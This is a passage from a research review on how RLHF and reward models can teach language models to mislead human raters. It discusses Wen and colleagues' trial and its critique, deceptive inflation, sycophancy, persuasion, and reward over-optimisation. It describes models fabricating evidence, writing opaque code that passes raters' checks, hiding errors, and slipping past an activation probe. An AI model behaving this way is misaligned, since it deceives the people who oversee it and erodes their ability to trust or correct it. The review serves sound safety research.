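The economic models describe what a policy trained on approval could do with its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tested what happens in practice by training small language models on feedback, asking people to judge answers from before and after the training, and comparing the verdicts with the truth. Raters approved more answers after training, although the models were hardly more accurate. Other researchers later found problems in the training setup that weaken this result.

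### The trial with human raters

The reading questions, which are about long texts, came from the QuALITY dataset, and the programming problems came from APPS. Wen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, both openly available models with about 7 billion parameters. They did the feedback training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

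They trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one from the reward model trained on human verdicts given without a time limit and the other from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward was the two-test check described earlier.

The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the first group and 20 for the second, but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining raters were probably more careful than a random group. They worked under the three- and ten-minute limits and could run programs on their own test cases. They did not know which version of the model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

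| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

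The error rate counts both wrong answers raters approved and right answers they rejected. It rose for 71% of the raters in the first row, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters do not explain the results.

Assuming accuracy did not change, the table also shows where the new approvals came from. For programs, approvals and rater errors both rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first row, raters approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 questions and rejected about 5 more right ones. Training on the raters' verdicts seems to have also made right answers slightly less convincing.

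Wen and colleagues checked whether raters had made less effort with the trained models. On reading questions, raters used the full three minutes for both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Rational inattention would predict more false approvals if convincing answers led raters to check less. These raters checked at least as much and still made more mistakes.

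In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the effect, not reinforcement learning in general. Part of the difference on reading questions, however, arose because the control training didn't reward better arguments, so raters often said they were unsure, which the study counts as not approving.

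### How the wrong answers changed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after feedback training, but its later fabrications were more convincing. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations containing detailed economic estimates, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model was also better at choosing real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

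The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. Afterwards it usually stuck to its answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot. With fewer contradictions and obvious fallacies to warn raters, wrong answers looked more like right ones.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of the three to five tests raters wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the full test suite, while the earlier model's passed 58.1%. The earlier program was clearly organised, so the rater noticed a missing condition without running it. The trained model's program was so tangled that the rater relied on three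 tests, all of which it passed.

Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more paths through the code. They also had fewer of the lines that raters looked for first, such as ones that would crash on unusual inputs. Wen and colleagues describe the loss of readability only for wrong programs, so it is unclear whether correct programs also became harder to read.

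A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, even after they tried to improve the method. In earlier work, a similar detector had distinguished the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance.

### Comparing the results with the ceiling

The ceiling for this trial follows from the models' accuracy and the raters' threshold, which is about one half on both tasks given the raters' pay. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examines the trial's code and reports accuracies of about 52% for the question-answering model before training, about 50% after it, and about 35% for the starting programming model.

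The error rate of a calibrated rater with an approval threshold of one half also can't exceed the model's accuracy. If she rejected every answer, she would be wrong only about the correct ones, so her error rate would equal the model's accuracy. Approving an answer instead lowers her expected error rate if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and she approves only such answers.

| After feedback training | Accuracy | Highest false positive rate for a calibrated rater | Measured | Highest error rate for a calibrated rater | Measured |
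|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, verdicts on similar answers | about 50% | about 100% | 65.1% | about 50% | 58.5% |
| Reading questions, Chatbot Arena votes | about 50% | about 100% | 70.2% | about 50% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | about 35% | about 54% | 47.9% | about 35% | 45.7% |

The measured false positive rates are all below the ceiling. On two-option questions that the model gets right half the time, a calibrated rater with an approval threshold of one half might approve everything, so even a false positive rate of 70% does not prove that raters reasoned badly.

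In the first row, raters did worse than chance. If the false positive rate of 65% holds for all wrong answers, they approved only about 48% of right answers. The arguments had made them more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one, which could not happen to a calibrated rater.

This comparison is this report's inference, not Wen and colleagues', and their sampling of questions limits it. They chose 100 questions that both versions of the model answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one version answered correctly. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate the error rate on ordinary questions. If each answer received one verdict, 58.5% is between two and three standard errors above 50%. The first row is also the most extreme of three results.

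The sampling matters even more for programs. Only about 35% of the model's programs are right in general, but most of the programs that raters saw came from a set that was half right. A rater who had correctly learned the mix of right and wrong programs she was shown would approve more of them than someone who relied on the general rate, so the excess over 35% in the last row is not evidence that the raters were miscalibrated. This problem hardly arises for reading questions, because both figures are close to one half.

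Raters also judged answers from the earlier and later models without knowing which was which. Their average error rate across the two versions in the first row was 50.7%, about what guessing would give. A rater calibrated to the mixture could still be badly wrong about the trained model alone. The 58.5% is therefore best read as evidence that raters did not know the new policy, like the unaware rater who kept using the old model's figures.

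### Problems in the training setup

Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the trial and found that the question-answering model almost always gave the same letter, whatever the question. About 98% of its answers were A in some runs and B in others. The model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time before feedback training.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o, a larger language model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to determine the answer, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as insufficient. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's response, so they could not check an argument against the story.

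In the economic models' terms, the sender usually didn't know the truth and the receiver that set the reward couldn't check anything, so even a quotation was cheap talk. Training could therefore hardly reward accuracy, and instead rewarded arguments that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. They also told the model that a fact checker would mark which quotations matched the story. As the reward rose, accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed most of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall here, so the earlier decline may depend on the choice of model or prompt.

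The programming setup had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, less readable code, although they would be surprised if it explained most of the effect.

The article by Chandna and colleagues includes a reply from the original researchers, who say that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argue that people with little time cannot check long texts either, and that many companies cut inputs short during training. They point out that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not mention these choices and presented the setup as standard practice.

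The rerun shows that feedback training can improve accuracy when the reward depends on the evidence. No human raters judged the answers, so it is unclear whether the remaining wrong ones became more convincing. A model could reach 72% accuracy and also become better at defending its wrong answers. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the human part of the trial with the corrected setup.

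### When the rater cannot see what happened

Wen and colleagues' results fit a theory that predicts rewards for hiding errors. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied feedback from a person who sees only part of what an AI system did. The person forms a belief about the rest and scores the system by the value she expects. Standard RLHF treats this score as if she had seen everything, so training raises

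apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is how far a person's score exceeds the true value, and underestimation is how far it falls short. For any one outcome, at least one of them is zero.

In their main example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failed one −4 and an untouched system 0. A user who sees an error gives a score of −4. If the agent hides the error, she may think a failed installation and an untouched system are equally likely and give a score of −2. Hiding the error raises the score by 2 points, although the installation is still broken.

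Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the person overestimates it more. The other failure they describe is overjustification, where the policy gives up something of real value to correct an underestimate. If the user assumed that silence always meant failure, as she should under the theory of unraveling, the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. But she would also score an untouched system −4, so an agent that had done nothing wrong would gain by filling the screen with proof. Lang and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that clutters its output with verbose logs.

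They prove that if standard RLHF leads to a policy that is not truly optimal, the policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The truly optimal policy has the highest true value, so another policy can look better only if the person overestimates it more or underestimates it less.

In a blog post about the paper, Lang applies this to answers that are simply right or wrong. Overestimation means approving wrong answers, and underestimation means rejecting right ones. If training improves apparent performance without changing accuracy, raters must approve a larger share of wrong answers, reject a smaller share of right ones, or both. Lang notes that Wen and colleagues found the increase in approved wrong answers but not the decrease in rejected right ones, and he expects the decrease to appear in tests with more models and tasks.

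Lang and colleagues note that if the person rating answers knew the model's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and true values would be equal on average, and the incentive to mislead would disappear. This depends on how the rater's belief becomes a reward. Their rater gives a score that rises in proportion to the value she expects, so the model gains nothing on average by persuading her. In the earlier result, a model could get 37.5% of its wrong answers past a calibrated rater because that rater approved everything above a threshold. Asking raters for probabilities instead of verdicts would therefore remove some of the incentive to mislead, but only if the raters were calibrated.

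Having too little time to check evidence is not quite the same as being unable to see it. Wen and colleagues' raters could see the whole passage and run any program, but they did not have time to finish checking. Lang acknowledges this difference and leaves the connection to future work. The reward models in the trial fit the theory better because they never saw the passage.

### When raters prefer agreement

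Raters can also reward wrong answers that they are able to check. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe, even when that belief is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how feedback training can make it more common.

They start from the ideal result of training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each possible answer becomes more likely in proportion to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how strongly training pursues the reward. The odds that the model agrees with a user's false belief then change as follows:

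odds after training = odds before × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers / average of e^(βr) over correcting answers)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers all score one point more than correcting ones. With β = 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to about 40%, and with β = 2 to about 65%. If agreeing answers scored a point less, β = 1 would lower the share to about 8%. A model that already corrects the user nearly every time has few agreeing answers to amplify, so training changes its behaviour much less.

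Under light training, the direction of the change depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few very high scores can reverse it. Suppose that correcting answers all score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Agreeing answers average 0.4, so light training makes them less common. But with β = 1, the answers that score 4 gain enough weight to raise agreement from 20% to about 37%.

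The formula applies to any behaviour, including defending a wrong answer with a convincing argument. Training makes that behaviour more common whenever it is overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards, even if the starting model rarely does it. The bias toward a behaviour must come from the reward, since training only amplifies that bias.

To see how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the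 prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before feedback training.

So on most prompts these rewards favoured the correction, and optimising for them made answers more honest. Feedback training can make a model less misleading on some questions and more misleading on others, and an average can hide both changes.

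Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer answers that agree with it. This hypothesis is untested. On Chatbot Arena, the people who write the prompts also vote on the answers, and those votes supplied one of the rewards in Wen and colleagues' trial.

The evidence also provides little information about how people respond to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for measuring sycophancy and found that none of them explicitly measured how humans perceive it. Shapira and colleagues' experiments likewise use reward models, not people.

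Raters' incomplete information and their preference for agreement call for different remedies. Showing raters more would reduce the rewards for hiding errors but might not change their preference for being told they are right. Wen and colleagues' control experiment rewarded true correctness, which removed both problems at once, so it cannot show which one mattered more. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues suggests that missing information mattered more on reading questions, although they gave the full story to the model as well as to the reward model.

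### Training aimed directly at persuasion

In ordinary feedback training, any increase in persuasiveness is a side effect. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instead trained some models specifically to persuade. Their three experiments included almost 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and they checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

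Training AI models to persuade increased their effect on people's views by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%. Personalizing messages or using larger models mattered less. The models became more persuasive mainly by giving more information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

This partly fits the economic models. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence without discounting enough for its quality, as the raters did with invented statistics. But these participants were reporting political opinions, which have no right answer, so the experiments don't yield a false positive rate. False claims can also move someone towards a reasonable view, and true claims towards an unreasonable one. The loss of accuracy does show that rewarding a system for changing minds doesn't ensure that its arguments stay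 true.

### Results that found no increase

Some researchers have compared models before and after preference training and found no increase in dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied models that, instead of refusing a harmful request or complying with it, give an answer that looks dangerous but is deliberately wrong. In two model families, Tülu-3 and MiroThinker, it compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Fake answers were slightly more common before the preference training, but the difference was not statistically significant.

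This result is evidence against the idea that preference training makes every kind of deceptive answer more common. It is weaker evidence about answers meant to win approval, because the prompt offered faking as an option and explained why the model might do it. A model that fakes a dangerous recipe to avoid causing harm also has a different incentive from one that defends a wrong answer to get a higher score. The citation study described earlier is closer to ordinary answers, and most of the rise in fabrication there also came before preference training.

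None of these experiments measured how often human raters approve wrong answers from a model released in 2025 or 2026. Wen and colleagues tested only two small models on two tasks, with fairly experienced raters who gave a single verdict on each answer. More capable models make fewer errors, so training has fewer to amplify, but their remaining errors may be harder to find. Researchers could separate these effects by having raters judge the same model before and after feedback training on questions it gets wrong both times, with the source text available to the reward model throughout.

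## Experiments on what explanations do to human acceptance

The trials in the previous section compared models before and after training, so both the answers and the arguments for them changed. Other researchers have kept the answer fixed and varied only the justification, to test whether it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them accept more of both. Most of their participants were members of the public deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice.

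### Two rates behind one average

People show appropriate reliance when they follow advice that is right and override advice that is wrong. If a decision has two options and the AI gives right advice a share a of the time, then

accuracy of decisions = a × share of right advice accepted + (1 − a) × share of wrong advice overridden

The share of wrong advice overridden is one minus the false positive rate.

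Suppose that people accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, and that adding explanations raises both figures by 10 points. The explanations haven't helped people tell right advice from wrong. Yet if the AI is right 75% of the time, their accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, because most of the extra advice they accept is right. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 60%, and if it is right a quarter of the time, their accuracy falls from 55% to 50%. An experimenter who reports only average accuracy may therefore credit explanations with a gain that comes from using an accurate AI.

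Schemmer and colleagues also take people's first judgments into account. They measure how often people adopt correct advice, and how often people whose first judgment was correct keep it when the advice is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which discusses AI assistance for raters, calls this a richer framework for studying the trade-off between trusting AI too much and too little.

The best-known early result comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Previous studies had found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the person working with the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this gain, and they made people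 more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent explanations in any style, so researchers can use them to vary how persuasive an explanation is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

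Explanations made people follow the AI more often but had no significant effect on accuracy. Only neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase in reliance over showing the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off in the most persuasive condition, where explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, and people also took longer to decide.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more, so it is unsurprising that accuracy stayed flat. If the AI is right 70% of the time, a rise of 5 percentage points in the acceptance of both kinds of prediction improves accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

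Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted acceptance of right and wrong advice separately from the start. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, but did not work in the trade, whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that GPT-5.1's advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw an explanation with the advice. Independently of this, half saw the model's verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the car's specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict.

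| What the researchers added to the advice | Right advice accepted, without and with | Wrong advice accepted, without and with | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | 69.9%, 74.6% | 60.0%, 62.3% | +2.9 points |
| Separate verdicts, all listings | 69.8%, 74.7% | 58.1%, 64.2% | +2.2 points |
| Separate verdicts, where they agreed | 70.8%, 80.0% | 62.5%, 75.0% | +3.8 points |
| Separate verdicts, where they disagreed | 68.8%, 69.4% | 53.8%, 53.3% | +0.6 points |

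In the first row, explanations increased the acceptance of right advice by 4.7 points, while people overrode wrong advice about as often (37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%). That fall is not statistically significant, but each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, so the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval for the override rate with explanations runs from roughly 32% to roughly 44%. The gain in accuracy only narrowly passed the researchers' pre-registered test.

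The average accuracy gain of 3.8 points in the third row hides an opposite effect. People who saw two agreeing verdicts accepted three quarters of the wrong advice, up from 62.5%. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, so it could make the same mistake twice. A user who asks a chatbot to confirm its answer in a second way may be reassured for equally poor reasons.

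Participants would have done better by always accepting the advice. They were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the condition, while the AI was right 75% of the time. When they overrode it, they introduced an error about twice as often as they corrected one. Anything that made them accept the advice more often was therefore likely to help, regardless of what information it gave about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the system reached its advice but gave people no new evidence for checking it.

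### When people can check the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents they could open. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third only a restatement of the verdict and the certainty.

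All three groups relied on the AI to a similar extent, using 73% of its right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones overall. People checked less when they got a real explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The costly-check model in an earlier section predicts this fall in checking. It also predicts an increase in wrong approvals, which the experiment did not detect. Warren and colleagues think that the explanation, alone or with one document, often gave people enough information to decide.

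Easy access to the evidence probably mattered too. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of participants clicked the links. In a pilot for this experiment, participants had unlimited time to say whether each claim was true. They tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added the time limit. The pilot had only a handful of participants, but their behaviour suggests that a justification has less influence when people have the evidence at hand and time to read it.

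Participants did not know where the documents came from, though some guessed the source from the style. They treated documents with statistics as more credible. Similarly, a rater in Wen and colleagues' trial cited invented figures as a reason to agree. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints this experiment, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its decision.

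The clearest evidence that arguments can help comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In one of their four experiments, students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then received advice on some of them. For some students, the advice was a one-line hint naming an answer. Others had a conversation with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for that answer. When the advice contradicted a student's own confident answer and the student got no feedback, the share who switched was:

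| Form of the advice | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line hint | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The conversations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 16 points and of right answers by 56. If right and wrong advice were equally common, 44% of the answers students adopted after a hint would be right, compared with 63% after a conversation. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a justification can help people tell right advice from wrong as well as make them more compliant. Students could check an argument about a physics puzzle against what they already knew, whereas a car buyer has little way to check a model's reasons for calling a price fair.

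The advantage of right answers depended on the question. In the two experiments where the last conversation was about the question a student had been least sure of, the assistant persuaded students of wrong answers about as often as right ones. People check a justification against their own knowledge, so they are least able to catch a wrong one on the questions where they most need advice.

### Explanations written to mislead

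Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied explanations for false verdicts. They asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each statement true or false, and participants could change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older language model.

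Without an explanation, a wrong AI verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Explanations for wrong verdicts also changed people's ratings more than explanations for right ones. Part of that difference may arise because people who already lean towards the right answer can shift their ratings further when the AI contradicts them.

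The AI's verdicts were wrong half the time, so they gave no evidence of whether a headline was true, and a calibrated reader would have ignored them. Participants could not have known this, because the researchers revealed the deception only at the end. Many apparently assumed that the AI was much better than chance.

People believed false headlines less when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow from it even if it were true. Higher scores on a standard test of reflective thinking gave no significant protection. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation. Feedback training made arguments more consistent in Wen and colleagues' trial, so it may remove the flaw that readers are best at spotting.

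Danry and colleagues kept only the best explanations, so the results apply to a sender that selects its arguments carefully. The trivia results need some caution, because the paper gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement, although flight recorders are orange. The figures above come from the news headlines.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied attacks that use explanations to win trust in wrong answers. Users reported nearly identical trust in adversarial and benign explanations.

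### Whether people learn to discount a poor source

Unlike the receivers in most of the economic models, people who use chatbots have to learn from experience how reliable the source is. Jones and colleagues tested how well students do this. They gave some students an assistant that was right in four conversations and gave others an assistant that was wrong in all four. In a fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often the student adopted its answer.

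| The last question was one the student was | Feedback after each conversation | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the unreliable assistant much less. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference to trust. The first two rows come from separate experiments. The last two come from one experiment that assigned feedback at random, and they show the same pattern.

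Even with feedback, students discounted the source less than the theory implies. Every question had two options, so an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because a student can pick the opposite answer. After four errors in a row, 21% still gave up a correct answer they had been confident about. But four conversations are a small sample, and students had no assurance that the assistant would keep being wrong.

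Feedback also made students more likely to accept a wrong answer. In the third row, where the assistant argued for a wrong answer, 67% of students accepted it after seeing proof that the assistant had been right four times, compared with 38% of students who got no feedback on the same record. People who learn that a source is usually right become easier to mislead when it errs, which fits the earlier result that a calibrated rater can accept more wrong answers from a more accurate model.

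Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study also received feedback after every decision, but the explanations still seemed to make them accept wrong predictions more often. The results probably differ because participants could learn different things from the feedback. Four failures out of four show that a source is bad, whereas feedback on a system that is right 70% of the time shows its average accuracy but gives little help in picking out the wrong predictions.

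Students' trust started high, and the assistant persuaded most of those who disagreed with it before it had any track record. Trust fell when students saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, which used paid adults and gave feedback throughout, GPT-5 persuaded people to accept its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The AI persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% in the same two cases, which was not a significant difference.

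Human advisers were also less convincing when they were wrong. In the last conversation they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Human advisers did worst when defending a false answer they had themselves rejected. The gap between right and wrong answers was smaller for GPT-5, which is consistent with the worry that a language model can argue equally well for either side, but the difference between human and AI advisers was not significant.

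### What the results mean for the economic models

Without feedback, people in these experiments behaved like the rater who does not know that the policy has changed. They kept trusting the source more than it deserved, so the ceiling on wrong approvals does not protect them. With feedback, their trust became better calibrated, at least for the source as a whole.

It is less clear whether people discount a source that has a stake in persuading them. The students knew that their adviser might be wrong, but the researchers did not tell them that it had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the feedback experiment with the consistently wrong assistant, students noticed that it was often wrong but were about as likely to suspect honest mistakes as deliberate deception. The closest evidence is Jin and colleagues' game of complicated reports, in which players knew what senders stood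 to gain and still guessed too high.

The participants were students, crowdworkers and car buyers. Trained raters may do better because they practise, judge many similar answers and sometimes know the subject well. Real expertise seems to help. Participants who knew more about cars were better at overriding wrong advice, but those who merely rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline were not protected. But practice does not replace feedback, which raters seldom get, and the raters who passed the practice round in Wen and colleagues' trial were still misled.

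Raters may also receive explanations from a second AI system that helps them judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the experiments on lay users make it plausible. *Human-AI Complementarity* also cites research on disinformation in which written explanations improved non-experts' accuracy but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

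In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of verdicts that people accepted from about 67% to 72%, and about 78% of the accepted verdicts were right with or without explanations. This is good for users, who accept more correct advice at the same accuracy. It can be bad for a developer who trains a model on these acceptances, because the training would reward the model for adding an explanation to every answer, right or wrong.

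## Reward models and AI judges as receivers

The people in these experiments decided for themselves whether to accept an answer. In feedback training, people see only some of the model's answers, and a reward model or an AI judge (a language model that grades or compares outputs) scores the rest. These learned receivers don't adjust to what the sender does, a weakness that the rater in the economic models lacks.

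### A receiver that does not react

A reward model scores a response using only the prompt and the response itself. Until developers retrain it, the same prompt and response get the same score, regardless of which policy wrote the response or how often that policy writes similar ones. Developers can tell an AI judge in its prompt who wrote the answer and what the author stood to gain. But its weights also stay fixed until it is retrained, and it normally starts each task with no record of earlier ones.

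The sender also gets many attempts. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to only 5% of wrong answers, and developers generate 16 answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score. If all 16 are wrong, the chance that the one they keep has a high score is 56%. With 64 wrong answers, it is 96%. A reward model that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers can therefore make many on the answers that training selects.

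The ceiling on wrong approvals does not hold for a frozen scorer, which behaves like the unaware rater who kept using the old policy's figures. That rater believed convincing answers were right 87% of the time. If training made every answer convincing, a scorer using the same figure would give an average estimate of 87%, although the model was still right only 60% of the time. Developers could look for this gap by comparing the scorer's average estimate with the model's accuracy on a small expert-checked sample.

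### Retraining as a late reply

When developers collect new human judgments of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model on them, the receiver responds to the change in policy. This corrects mistakes that the reward model makes and raters do not. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to 320 wrong answers, and raters who look at them would approve 200. Retraining can teach the reward model to reject the 120 that raters would not approve, but not the other 200, because the new labels would confirm their high scores. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help.

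The policy then trains against the corrected scorer and can exploit the scorer's remaining errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining on new human feedback slows the growth of the gap between score and quality, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Choice blindness and the quality of labels

Retraining also depends on raters' labels being meaningful. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this using choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the alternative. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. In four cases, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked why it was better.

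The workers failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In 21% of the swapped cases, they defended the response they had rejected, citing details from it. In about 35%, their reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, and in a similar share the reasons were too vague to match either.

The experiment suggests that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of why she chose an answer, which matters if developers use such explanations to check labels. The page showed only one response, though, which made the swap harder to spot. The experiment does not show that the labels were wrong, because the workers had recorded their choices before the swap. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, which is more direct evidence that the labels are noisy.

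Wu then trained reward models after deliberately flipping some of the labels. Flipping 10% at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when Wu flipped about 16% of labels for the model with 86 million parameters, or 33% for the one with 2 billion.

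Errors on close comparisons did much more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, 40% of the smaller model's preferences changed. Flipping the 30% with the largest differences changed 23%. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so random flipping likely understates the problem.

Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half the labels were wrong, so that they carried no information, the picks were no better than random according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But the faulty model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

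### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation happens when further training against a score makes true quality worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without collecting huge numbers of human labels. They treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as true quality and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model's answers against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

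Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and let d be its square root. The gold scores closely followed two formulas:

gain from picking the best of n answers = d × (α − β × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

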